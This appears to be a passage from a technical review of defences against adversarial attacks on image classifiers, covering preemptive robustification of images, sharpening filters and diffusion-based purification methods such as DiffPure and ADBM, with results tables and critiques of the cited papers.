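When they enlarged both budgets to make the changes easier to see, colours became more vivid and object edges crisper. Features that people also use, such as the snow on a mountain peak or the colour of a fox's fur, stood out more. Liang and Pun also observe stronger texture and contrast in robustified images, but they consider it a weakness of such methods that people cannot easily interpret the changes.

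### Training a classifier for robustified images

The search works with whatever classifier the service already has, but a cooperative service could also train one for the purpose. Moon and colleagues call their procedure preemptively robust training. For each training image, it does three things:

1. It moves the image within δ so that the loss for the true label falls.
2. It attacks the moved image with PGD, within ε.
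3. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

Ordinary adversarial training consists of the second and third steps, applied to the original image. In principle, the first step should use the full bi-level search, but running it on every image in every pass through the training data would take far too long. Moon and colleagues drop the inner attack from this step and minimise the loss at the moved image, as for an unadversarial example, using only one gradient step. On CIFAR-10, this adds little computation compared with the attack in the second step, which takes ten gradient computations.

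Ordinary adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy because it pushes the boundary between classes away from the original images. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with a cat at 0.45 and a dog at 0.55, and both budgets are 0.1. Adversarial training requires the label "cat" from 0.35 to 0.55 and the label "dog" from 0.45 to 0.65. These ranges overlap, so no classifier can satisfy both requirements.

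Preemptively robust training first moves the cat to 0.35 and the dog to 0.65. The classifier must now label everything from 0.25 to 0.45 "cat" and everything from 0.55 to 0.75 "dog", which a boundary at 0.5 does. This boundary also classifies both originals correctly, although each is only 0.05 away from it. Real photographs of different classes are usually much further apart relative to the budget, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

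The new training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.72 to 88.54 per cent in the L-infinity setting. Ordinarily trained networks reach about 95 per cent, so this recovers only part of the accuracy usually lost. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from 56.24 to 61.01 per cent.

A drawback of the scheme is that unprotected pictures may now lie close to the boundary, where a small attack can push them across. Moon and colleagues do not report how their trained network performs on attacked images that have not been robustified, so the size of this risk is unknown.

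### Results against a grey-box attacker

The CIFAR-10 tests used all 10,000 test images and a WideResNet-34-10, and the ImageNet tests used 10,000 randomly chosen images and a ResNet-50. The baseline classifiers were adversarially trained. For CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues chose the baseline version that did best on the test images, which slightly favours the baseline. The owner and the attacker had equal budgets in every test.

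The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly. "Standard" means ordinary adversarial training and "preemptive" means preemptively robust training.

| Test and budget | Training | Images | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Standard | Original | 86.72 | 54.59 | 51.68 |
| | Standard | Robustified | 86.72 | 86.23 | 81.70 |
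| | Preemptive | Robustified | 88.54 | 87.10 | 82.88 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Standard | Original | 90.85 | 71.90 | 71.21 |
| | Standard | Robustified | 90.85 | 84.81 | 83.56 |
| | Preemptive | Robustified | 92.57 | 91.81 | 89.32 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | Standard | Original | 56.24 | 32.03 | 27.52 |
| | Standard | Robustified | 56.24 | 55.79 | 47.14 |
| | Preemptive | Robustified | 61.01 | 59.66 | 48.24 |
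| ImageNet, L2, 3.0 | Standard | Original | 54.99 | 32.07 | 27.58 |
| | Standard | Robustified | 55.05 | 51.70 | 43.32 |
| | Preemptive | Robustified | 61.60 | 58.13 | 43.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robustification added 30.0 points under AutoAttack, and the new training added another 1.2. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gains were 19.6 and 1.1 points. The new training contributed more on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, where it added 5.8 points to the 12.4 from robustification.

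The search reinforces the classifier's own labels, so in practice robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 94 per cent of the correctly labelled images withstood the attack with either classifier. On ImageNet at 4/255, 84 per cent did with standard training and 79 per cent with preemptive training. Preemptive training still raised robust accuracy slightly on ImageNet, because the classifier labelled more images correctly before the attack.

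The gain of 30 points also reflects a fairly weak starting point. The classifier that led RobustBench in April 2026 kept 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack without any change to the image. Its clean accuracy is about 20 points higher, so a method that preserves its labels could add at most about 20 points.

Moon and colleagues also applied their search to smoothed classifiers and tested a white-box attacker who tries to reconstruct the original image first.

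### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

After robustification, PGD almost stopped working. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it changed the outcome for about one image in 200, while AutoAttack did so for one in 20. Robustification widened the gap between the two attacks in all four settings. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gap was 4.5 points for the original images, 8.7 for the robustified images and 11.4 when the classifier was also preemptively trained.

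Moon and colleagues do not explain this, but the most likely cause is that PGD is part of the defence. The search attacks each image with 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, then changes the image to make that attack fail. Testing the result with another 20 steps of PGD mainly shows that the search achieved this. AutoAttack also uses a different loss and a random search, which the owner's search did not prepare the image for.

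Weak gradients may contribute. The search drives the loss around xᵣ close to zero, where PGD can stall because of a rounding problem that AutoAttack was built to avoid. Separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Moon and colleagues report only the combined figure.

The threshold from Lemma 1 can be used to check how far PGD underestimated the worst-case loss. Moon and colleagues measured the highest loss they could find around robustified versions of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, and for 99.3 per cent of them it was below 0.693. If these had been the true maxima, no attack within the budget could have succeeded on more than 0.7 per cent of those images. Yet AutoAttack succeeded on between 3.5 and 8 per cent, depending on the norm and the classifier. The true maximum was therefore above the threshold for at least two or three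 in every hundred images, even though the measured loss was below it.

PGD may not estimate the worst case well for robustified images, because each one is made by searching for places where PGD fails. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reaches similar losses from many different starting points, which suggested that it was a good estimate, but they tested natural images. The AutoAttack column is the better guide to these results, though it is still only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

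A stronger attack in the inner loop, with more random starts or several losses, might close some of the gap, but it would add to the already heavy computation.

### Computing time

Each of the 100 rounds needs 20 gradient computations for the attack and one for the owner's update, for a total of 2,100 per image. Wang and colleagues timed the method at 28 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 43 seconds for an ImageNet image on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, so protecting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one after another would take more than three days. Extra random starts can run in parallel, but the 20 steps of an attack must run in order because each starts from the result of the previous one.

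Someone posting a single photograph might tolerate a half-minute delay, although a phone would take longer than an A100. The delay rules out live video and cameras in moving cars. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* describes it as hardly practical to run the classifier on each image and then solve an iterative optimisation problem. Later methods have cut the time per CIFAR-10 image to a few hundredths of a second.

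## Protecting an image when the classifier is unknown

Moon and colleagues' search needs the target classifier's gradients, which someone who posts a photograph rarely has. Copies of the picture may also reach services the owner has never heard of. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective changes to images, the protector controls a picture only until its release. After that, other people can compress it, restore it or feed it to any model.

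When the classifier is unknown, the owner has to compute the protection on a surrogate and rely on weaknesses that the surrogate shares with the target, as transfer attacks do. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* traces these weaknesses to faint statistical patterns that networks use and people do not perceive, and notes that a decade of changes in network design has not removed the weaknesses. If one change to an image can make many networks misclassify it, a change in the opposite direction may help many of them classify it correctly.

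### When a borrowed gradient helps

Let gₛ and gₜ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the image on the surrogate and on the target, and let θ be the angle between them. Suppose the owner moves the image a short distance d in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss fastest. The target's loss then changes by about

−d · ‖gₜ‖ · cos θ.

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At 0.3, the borrowed gradient lowers the target's loss 30 per cent as much as the target's own gradient would over the same distance. At 0 it has almost no effect, and if the cosine is negative, the protective change raises the target's loss, as an attack would.

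Wang and colleagues derive a similar formula in the February 2026 revision of their paper, but with the cosine squared, which appears to be an error. They keep only the part of the change that lies along the target's gradient, which already accounts for the angle, and then multiply by the cosine again. Because a squared cosine is never negative, their formula also cannot represent cases in which protection does harm.

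They report that the gradients of different adversarially trained networks are positively aligned on average, while those of an ordinary network are nearly perpendicular to other networks' gradients. Adversarially trained networks depend more on features that people can see, such as an object's outline, and other robust networks tend to use these too. The surrogate therefore has to be adversarially trained. Even then, a lower loss on the target makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

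### One network for the label, another for the gradients

Adversarially trained networks provide useful gradients but less reliable labels. Fast Preemption, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore uses separate networks for labels and gradients, whereas Moon and colleagues use one network for both. It takes its CIFAR-10 labels from a ResNeXt with 95.9 per cent clean accuracy and its gradients from a small adversarially trained PreActResNet-18, which is only 88.1 per cent accurate. Labelling adds almost no computing time because the ResNeXt runs once per image and computes no gradients.

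With the label fixed, the original version of the method changes the image in three steps:

1. **Forward step.** Make 20 copies of the image and add different random noise to each. On every copy, take one step of the fast gradient sign method in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss. Average the 20 shifts, and move the image by 70 per cent of the average.
2. **Backward step.** Make 20 new noisy copies and attack each one with a single step that raises the loss. Average these shifts, and move the image by 70 per cent of the average in the opposite direction.
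3. **Second backward step.** Repeat step 2 from the new position.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 120, the defence budget is 8 levels, and brightening the pixel lowers the loss on all 20 copies. If we ignore the random noise, the forward step computes a shift of +8 and adds 70 per cent of it, which raises the pixel to 125.6. The first backward step then computes the shift an attack would cause, which is −8. Subtracting 70 per cent of that shift would raise the pixel to 131.2, but the budget limits it to 128.

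Averaging matters for pixels where the copies disagree. If 14 copies give a brighter value and six a darker one, the average shift is only 3.2 levels and the forward step moves the pixel by 2.24. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of a slope that depends on the exact noise, relative to one that persists across the neighbourhood. Averaging 20 copies instead of using one raised accuracy under AutoAttack only slightly, from 85.4 to 85.9 per cent, but added no measurable time because the copies run in parallel. Replacing each single step with a multi-step PGD attack took about 20 times as long and gave no further improvement.

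### Where the gains came from

Wang and colleagues also changed Moon and colleagues' method one part at a time. The target in the table is an adversarially trained RaWideResNet-70-16 that was not used to compute the protection. The last two columns give its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with both budgets at 8/255.

| Source of labels | Source of gradients | Steps | Seconds per image | Clean | AutoAttack |
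|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | | | | 93.5 | 71.4 |
| Moon and colleagues' network | Moon and colleagues' network | 100 | 29 | 91.9 | 81.0 |
| ResNeXt | Moon and colleagues' network | 100 | 28 | 95.4 | 82.7 |
| ResNeXt | PreActResNet-18 | 100 | 26 | 95.3 | 85.9 |
| ResNeXt | PreActResNet-18 | 3 | 0.04 | 95.5 | 85.9 |

Better labels mainly improved clean accuracy. With the gradients still coming from Moon and colleagues' network, even perfect labels would have raised robust accuracy to only 83.1 per cent. The new surrogate contributed more to robustness. Cutting the procedure from 100 steps to three then saved nearly all the computing time without reducing robust accuracy.

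A more robust surrogate does not always protect images better. WideResNet-94-16 is much more robust than PreActResNet-18, with 74.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack against 58.6. In the 100-step version, it protected images better when the target was RaWideResNet, at 88.0 per cent. But when the target was XCiT-L12, a transformer (a network design that compares patches across the whole image), it gave 75.7 per cent, while the smaller surrogate gave 77.3. An owner who doesn't know the target cannot test which surrogate suits it, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to choose one.

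### Overfitting to the surrogate

Using 100 steps instead of three may protect an image better on the surrogate, but it can protect the image less well on another classifier. This is overfitting, because some of what the extra steps exploit is peculiar to the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues found that forward steps lowered the surrogate's loss fastest, but running 100 of them caused overfitting. Backward steps converged more slowly but transferred better. Running ten forward steps and then 90 backward ones reduced the overfitting. With only three steps, one forward and two backward worked better than three backward.

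Their explanation is that forward steps make the image "right" according to the surrogate, by strengthening the evidence for one class along nearly a single direction. Backward steps make it "not wrong", by countering attacks towards several other classes. The resulting change spreads over more directions, so more of it is likely to affect a different network. The revision presents this as a lemma, but the proof assumes most of what needs explaining, which is that the backward gradients overlap with the weaknesses the two networks share.

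The account also fits the three-step algorithm less well than longer attacks. In that algorithm, forward and backward steps both measure slopes on noisy copies of the current image, so without clipping they would move it by the same amount on average. With clipping, the amounts differ. From 125.6, the attack in a second forward step could shift the pixel by only 2.4 levels before reaching 128, so the step would move it by 1.7. In a backward step, the attack can shift the pixel the full 8 levels in the other direction, and the step then pushes the pixel up to the limit of 128. An attack's later gradients come from places where the loss has already risen only if the attack takes several steps.

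The 2026 revision renames the method Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense and reduces the optimisation to two rounds, or "epochs", on the surrogate. The analysis still uses the forward and backward moves, but each can now consist of several steps. Protecting a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.02 seconds, down from 0.04 in the original version, and protecting an ImageNet image takes 0.26 seconds, down from 1.3.

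### Results on unseen classifiers

The broadest test with published results for each model used nine CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, none of which had supplied the labels or gradients used to protect the images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their mean robust accuracy was 59.5 per cent on unprotected images, 72.3 per cent with Moon and colleagues' method and 77.3 per cent with Fast Preemption. Fast Preemption raised the robust accuracy of every classifier, by between 14.5 and 21.4 points. It also raised mean clean accuracy from 89.9 to 94.1 per cent, while Moon and colleagues' method left it almost unchanged at 89.8.

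Using the more robust WideResNet-94-16 as the surrogate gave a mean of only 74.8 per cent under attack and took 0.35 seconds per image. It did better than the small surrogate on the two most robust targets but did worse on the other seven.

The pattern on ImageNet was similar but weaker. A Swin-L classifier kept 67.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 without protection, 71.5 with Moon and colleagues' method and 77.1 with Fast Preemption. The 2026 revision extends the comparison to 11 models and seven attacks, and reports average gains of 5 points in robust accuracy and 3.7 in clean accuracy over earlier preemptive methods.

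Some preemptive methods do not transfer to unseen classifiers. Frosio and Kautz train their robustifier for a particular classifier. When Wang and colleagues tested it on an unseen WideResNet-94-16, accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.8 per cent, slightly below the 74.6 per cent without protection.

In these grey-box tests, the attacker computed AutoAttack directly on the target, so only the protection had to transfer. All nine targets were also considerably robust without protection, and even the weakest kept 42.4 per cent accuracy on unprotected images. Wang and colleagues describe the nine designs as representative of platforms such as Twitter and Facebook, but the variety of designs is little evidence that those platforms use adversarially trained classifiers. An owner who doesn't know the target won't know whether it was adversarially trained, and the method gives almost no protection if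 it wasn't.

### Sharpening a photograph as a defence

Ordinary networks must share some weaknesses, even if their individual gradients look nearly perpendicular, because transfer attacks between them often work. Liang and Pun looked for a shared weakness that an owner could counter without any surrogate. Their method, Fast Preemptive Robustification, is a standard sharpening filter:

xᵣ = clip(x + α · (K ∗ x)).

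K is a Laplacian kernel, a three-by-three grid of weights with 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else. The symbol ∗ means applying this grid at every pixel, separately for red, green and blue, by multiplying the pixel's value by 8 and subtracting the values of its eight neighbours. The coefficient α sets the sharpening strength, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Sharpening exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels and leaves flat areas unchanged. If a pixel is 0.6 and its neighbours are all 0.5, the kernel gives 8 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.5 = 0.8. With α at 0.1, sharpening adds a tenth of that, 0.08, so the pixel becomes 0.68. A pixel of 0.4 among the same neighbours would fall to 0.32, and one of 0.5 would stay the same.

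The method needs no label, so it cannot lock in a classifier's mistake as gradient-based protection can. It also needs no training or optimisation and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. But it has no fixed defence budget. The change of 0.08 in the example is about 20 levels out of 255, well above the 8 levels that Wang and colleagues allow, and stronger edges change more. Liang and Pun argue that sharpening is meant to make pictures look better, so people should mind it less than other changes of the same size. That may be true of holiday photographs, but the lack of a fixed budget makes it difficult to compare the method directly with those that keep changes within a small δ.

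### Do attacks remove detail?

Three earlier observations suggested sharpening. Adversarial perturbations concentrate in an image's finer detail, images with strong textures tend to be harder to attack, and images made robust by earlier methods look more textured than the originals. To test the connection, Liang and Pun attacked the same images on ten ordinary classifiers, averaged the ten perturbations for each image, and computed the cosine between this average and the image's Laplacian response, K ∗ x.

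With a single classifier or only a few attack iterations, the cosine was close to zero. With all ten classifiers and 1,000 iterations, its absolute value was about 0.2, and it approached 0.3 in the fifth of each image with the strongest detail. Two random directions in an image of 150,528 numbers typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.003. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so chance could produce somewhat larger values, but probably not 0.2.

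Averaging brings out the pattern because each perturbation has one part that the classifiers share and another that is specific to one classifier. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging ten perturbations shrinks them by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, and leaves the shared part intact.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe the cosine as significantly negative, but the section that reports the measurements says it rises to about 0.2. Only a negative value fits the defence. With 8 at the centre of the kernel, a negative cosine means that attacks tend to weaken detail, so sharpening the image in advance counteracts them. Some versions of the Laplacian have −8 at the centre and positive weights around it, which reverses the sign and may explain the discrepancy.

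Loss of detail accounts for about 4 per cent of the averaged perturbation's squared length, which is the square of the 0.2 cosine. This supports a more modest description than Liang and Pun's, which calls loss of detail a critical component of the shared weakness. Sharpening may also help in ways that the cosine does not measure, for example by making the object easier to classify.

### How well sharpening works

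Liang and Pun tested only transfer attacks. Six recent attack methods used either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer as the surrogate. Sharpening lowered their average success rate by 12.7 percentage points. It lowered the success rate of attacks computed on three surrogates at once, with an attack budget of 10/255, by 14.7 points. Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time without sharpening and 4.1 per cent with it.

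Most of the classifiers in these tests were ordinary ones, which Wang and colleagues' method could not protect against direct attack. The results do not conflict, because an attacker with the target's gradients can exploit any weakness in that network, while a transfer attacker depends on weaknesses that the target shares with the surrogate. Countering even a few of these shared weaknesses can make a transfer attack less likely to succeed. For four adversarially trained classifiers, sharpening reduced the attack success rate from 12.1 to 10.3 per cent. These tests do not show how sharpened images would fare against an attacker who had the target's gradients or knew about the sharpening.

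Stronger sharpening gave more protection but lowered clean accuracy. Averaged over 18 classifiers, clean accuracy was 95.0 per cent without sharpening, 94.8 at α = 0.1 and 93.4 at α = 0.25, the strongest setting tested. At the strongest setting, the nine convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small local patches, lost 2.6 points on average. The nine transformers and related designs lost only 0.5 on average, and a few of them became slightly more accurate. An owner who doesn't know which design a service uses can't tell how much accuracy will change.

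Compression after upload removes some of the fine detail that sharpening strengthens. Liang and Pun therefore tested attacked versions of sharpened images at JPEG quality settings of 70 and 40, where a lower number means heavier compression. Compression had a mild effect, and sharpened images remained harder to attack than unsharpened ones.

Because the filter doesn't depend on a classifier, an owner can also use it without knowing what the image will be used for. The benefit was smaller outside classification. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, sharpening at α = 0.25 raised the average score under one attack from 35.9 to 37.8 out of 100. For networks that locate objects in photographs, the score rose from 21.5 to 26.0. Liang and Pun attribute the modest gains to the attacks, which transferred poorly between networks and so left less damage for sharpening to prevent.

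## How purification removes a perturbation

Early purifiers used fixed filters to weaken an attack, and later ones use models that have learned what natural images look like.

### From filters to generative models

JPEG compression is one of the simplest purifiers. It stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes, so rounding may erase a faint perturbation. Blurring has a similar effect because it averages each pixel with its neighbours. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how several purifiers respond to clean images and found that both filters change an ordinary photograph very little. An informed attacker can therefore plan almost as if the filter weren't there.

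Generative models, which learn from many examples to produce realistic images, allow larger changes. The PixelDefend paper (2018) found that adversarial examples mostly have a low probability under a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, so its defense adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable. Defense-GAN (2018) uses a network that turns random numbers into images. It searches for the generated image closest to the one received, and the classifier labels that image instead.

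Energy-based models assign each image a number, which is low for natural images, and purify an image by changing it in small, partly random steps that reduce this number. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, credit a 2021 version with purifying images in only a few steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the limited success of these early purifiers to their generative models. Networks like the one in Defense-GAN tend to leave out some kinds of image, and energy-based models produce low-quality images.

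### DiffPure

Diffusion models produce better images than either. To train one, researchers add random noise to photographs at many different strengths, and a network learns to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until an image emerges. Nie and colleagues' method, DiffPure, starts from a partly noised copy of the received image instead. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes it as the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It has four steps:

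1. Choose a stopping time t\* between 0, which means no noise, and 1, which means almost pure noise.
2. Mix the received image xₐ with random noise ϵ, drawn separately for every pixel value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

   x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ϵ

3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0, in steps of 0.001. At each step, the network estimates which direction makes the image more probable at that noise level. The image moves a little in that direction and receives a small amount of fresh noise.
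4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The function α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the image fades while the noise gets stronger. The noise in step 2 is meant to overwhelm the perturbation, and step 3 then removes both.

DiffPure works very well against attackers who ignore it. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack against a CIFAR-10 classifier alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Purifying the same attacked images raised accuracy to 89.6 per cent, about the same as the 89.0 per cent on purified clean images. Accuracy is much lower against attackers who take the purifier into account.

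### One pixel at t\* = 0.1

With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.896, so the image is multiplied by 0.947 and the noise by 0.322. Diffusion models normally work on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.322 corresponds to about 41 of the 255 brightness levels.

Suppose an attack has raised a pixel from 120 to 128. Multiplying by 0.947 moves values slightly towards mid-grey, so the original value becomes 120.4 and the attacked value becomes 128.0. If the random noise then adds 20.5 levels to each, half its standard deviation, the results are 140.9 and 148.5. The attack now accounts for a difference of 7.6 levels, while the standard deviation of the noise is more than five times as large.

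The result of denoising depends on which values are natural at that point in the image. Nie and colleagues give the exact solution for a single value whose natural distribution is a bell curve. Suppose the pixel lies in a smooth patch of sky where natural values average 120 with a standard deviation of 10. By their solution, the best estimate of the original is 121.5 for a noised value of 148.5 and 121.1 for a noised value of 140.9, so the attack's change of 8 levels has shrunk to 0.4.

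DiffPure draws a plausible value around the best estimate rather than outputting the estimate itself. The standard deviation here is 9.7 levels, so the purified pixel might be 112 or 131. It typically ends up about 10 levels from the original, further than the attack moved it, but the attack has almost no influence on its final value.

Purification removes less of the attack where natural values vary more. At the edge of an object, the standard deviation might be 60 levels instead of 10. A small shift then looks like normal variation, so 5.3 of the attack's 8 levels survive. The table gives the same calculation for other stopping times, in brightness levels.

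| Stopping time t\* | Standard deviation of the noise | Attack left in the smooth area | Attack left at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

A later stopping time removes more of the attack but also more of the real image. If the pixel at the edge really is 60 levels brighter than average, the purified value is on average 39 levels brighter at t\* = 0.1 and only 8 levels brighter at t\* = 0.3. A real denoiser does better because it also uses the surrounding pixels, but the same trade-off applies.

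### What the theory supports

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only when they are identical, keeps falling as t grows, so for any tolerance there is some t\* at which they are close enough. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are at the stopping times DiffPure uses.

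Even after noise is added, a clean image and its attacked version can still be distinguishable. Suppose an attack shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels. At t\* = 0.1, a single noised value gives almost no evidence of the attack. But someone who knew the original image and the attack pattern could combine the evidence from every value, and the combined shift would be about ten times the standard deviation of the combined noise. This is because the shifts add up while the noise mostly cancels, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models. Noise at this level therefore does not hide the attack, so the denoiser has to remove most of the perturbation.

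A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original. With high probability, the L2 distance is at most

‖xₐ − x‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C′,

where γ grows with t\*, C depends mainly on the number of pixels, and C′ on how strongly the denoiser pulls. The first term is the size of the attack and the other two are the cost of purifying, which is a reason to keep t\* small. But the bound is too loose to show that the purified image is near the original. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.1, the second term alone is more than seven times the L2 size of the largest attack allowed at 8/255.

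Researchers choose t\* by experiment. Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t\* increased, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. They used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, 0.15 for ImageNet with 4/255, and 0.4 and 0.5 for large photographs of faces with 16/255. Lowering t\* from 0.1 to 0.075 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 89.0 to 91.0 per cent. *NADD* (2026) calls the damage from too much noise "purification error", which occurs when denoising leads back to an image of the wrong class.

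Using a single t\* for every image is also a compromise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes sample-specific noise injection, which estimates how much noise each input needs from how strongly the diffusion model pulls on it, and sets the noise level accordingly.

### Farther from the original but less sensitive

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images farther from the clean originals, although Nie and colleagues' example pictures appear to show the originals restored. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and purified them with the usual random sampler. The average L2 distance from the clean original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any value rose from 8 levels to about 81. A standard measure of visual similarity,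 which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distances also increased on ImageNet, with other attacks, and with a sampler that adds no noise during denoising.

Purification brought attacked images, as a group, closer to clean ones by a common statistical measure. But when Liu and Wei compared several purifiers and stopping times, the combination that brought the images closest to clean ones did not reliably give the highest robustness. The theorem about distributions therefore cannot explain most of the benefit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers seldom restored the original response and more often smoothed the perturbation.

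Liu and Wei attribute this effect to compression and randomness. To separate the two, they took many slightly altered versions of an image, at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. Purifying every version with the same random draws reduced the average distance to 0.24. They also purified one image repeatedly with fresh draws, and the results lay 3.28 from their centre. The random draws therefore largely determine the purified image, and small changes to the input make little difference. The smooth patch of sky behaved the same way.

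Compression helps because the classifier is less likely to give different labels to images that lie close together. Liu and Wei define a compression rate for a purifier f with its random draws fixed:

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

At a rate of 0.2, purification shrinks a small change η to a fifth of its original size. In tests of three samplers against an attacker who knew the draws, more images kept the right label when the compression was stronger.

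| Sampler | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noising step, random denoising | 0.195 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| Noising, random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| Noising, deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

Liu and Wei derived the predictions without attacking the purifier. They measured the smallest perturbation that fools the bare classifier on each purified clean image, then counted how many images would survive an attack reduced by the compression rate. The predictions are fairly close, though too high for two of the samplers. One likely reason is that Liu and Wei measured compression with random changes, while an attacker looks for directions in which the purifier compresses less.

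The noising step shrinks differences by at most about 10 per cent, so the denoiser produces most of the compression. It pulls images strongly towards each other along directions in which natural images hardly vary, as in the smooth area of the pixel example, and much less along directions in which they vary a lot, as at the edge. An attack that resembles a natural change to the picture can therefore survive purification.

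Randomness also protects the image, because the best attack depends on the purifier's random draws. Attacks computed for two different sets of draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.08. For the purifier with noising and random denoising, accuracy under PGD was 71.9 per cent when the attacker didn't know the draws and 23.7 per cent when the attacker did. Liu and Wei count only the second figure as genuine robustness.

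That seems too strict, since a real attacker would not know the draws. But an attacker may still find a perturbation that works for most of them, so randomness could help less as attacks improve, whereas compression does not depend on keeping anything secret.

### Keeping more of the received image

DiffPure loses some clean accuracy because it uses the received image only once, before denoising begins. A variant from 2022 steers every denoising step towards the received image. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *ADBM*. The guided variant had slightly higher clean accuracy, 93.2 per cent against 92.5, but only about half DiffPure's accuracy under a strong attack. The received image contains the perturbation, so steering towards it can restore the perturbation.

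Pei and colleagues try to keep only the parts of the image that attacks damage least. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to narrow ones that carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Across several models and attacks, they found that attacks disturbed both amplitude and phase more in narrower waves. DiffPure's noise, in contrast, damages waves of every width.

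Their method, FreqPure, adds a correction to each denoising step:

1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. Replace the amplitudes of its broad waves with those of the received image.
3. Keep the phases of its broad waves within a small range of those in the received image.
4. Leave the narrow waves as the diffusion model produced them, and continue denoising from the corrected image.

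The method does not copy the phases outright because attacks disturb them somewhat even in the broad waves. *MANI-Pure* (2025) combines this correction with noise adapted to each image, instead of adding the same amount everywhere. Both methods assume that attacks mainly affect fine detail. That was true of the attacks Pei and colleagues measured, but an attacker who knows the defense has reason to target the broad waves, which the defense preserves.

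### Training the denoiser on attacks

An ordinary diffusion model learns to recover clean images from noised versions of them, but a purifier applies it to noised versions of attacked images. The calculation for a whole image showed that the noise at t\* = 0.1 does not hide the difference between clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues therefore train the denoiser to recover the clean original from a noised attacked image, and they call the result an adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM).

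The perturbation is known during training, so the training formula can set how much of it should remain at each stage. For the pixel that an attack raised from 120 to 128, about 7.6 of the 8 levels remain at t\* = 0.1. The formula leaves 2.1 levels halfway through denoising and none at the end. The network learns to predict the random noise plus a suitable share of the perturbation, so removing its prediction removes both.

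To create the training attacks, Li and colleagues run three PGD steps through the denoiser and the classifier, looking for perturbations that still cause a mistake after denoising. They keep the noise level and the random draws fixed while computing each attack, because changing them would make the search much less effective. The classifier's weights stay the same throughout. The extra training takes about a tenth as many steps as the original diffusion model needed.

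ADBM had 91.9 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, below DiffPure's 92.5 per cent, but its average accuracy under three kinds of strong attack was 4.4 points higher. The improvement also held for other classifiers. An ADBM trained with one network gave a smaller network 52.9 per cent average accuracy under attack, close to the 53.1 per cent from an ADBM trained for the smaller network.

Li and colleagues also prove that ADBM would restore the original perfectly if its training loss fell to zero. In practice the loss can't reach zero because several different originals could have produced the same noisy image. The theorem supports ADBM's training objective but gives no guarantee for a real purifier.

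### Fewer denoising steps

Purification with DiffPure is slow because each denoising step runs a large network. Nie and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1 on a V100 GPU, about 190 times as long as the classifier alone. An ImageNet image at t\* = 0.15 took 17.1 seconds.

A deterministic sampler can take much larger steps. It estimates the clean image from the predicted noise, then moves directly to a lower noise level without adding new noise. With only one step, it outputs its first estimate, which for the patch of sky would be the best estimate of 121.5, not a random value around it. Li and colleagues compared this sampler with DiffPure's random one on CIFAR-10, starting from the same amount of noise. The times are for one image on an RTX 3090.

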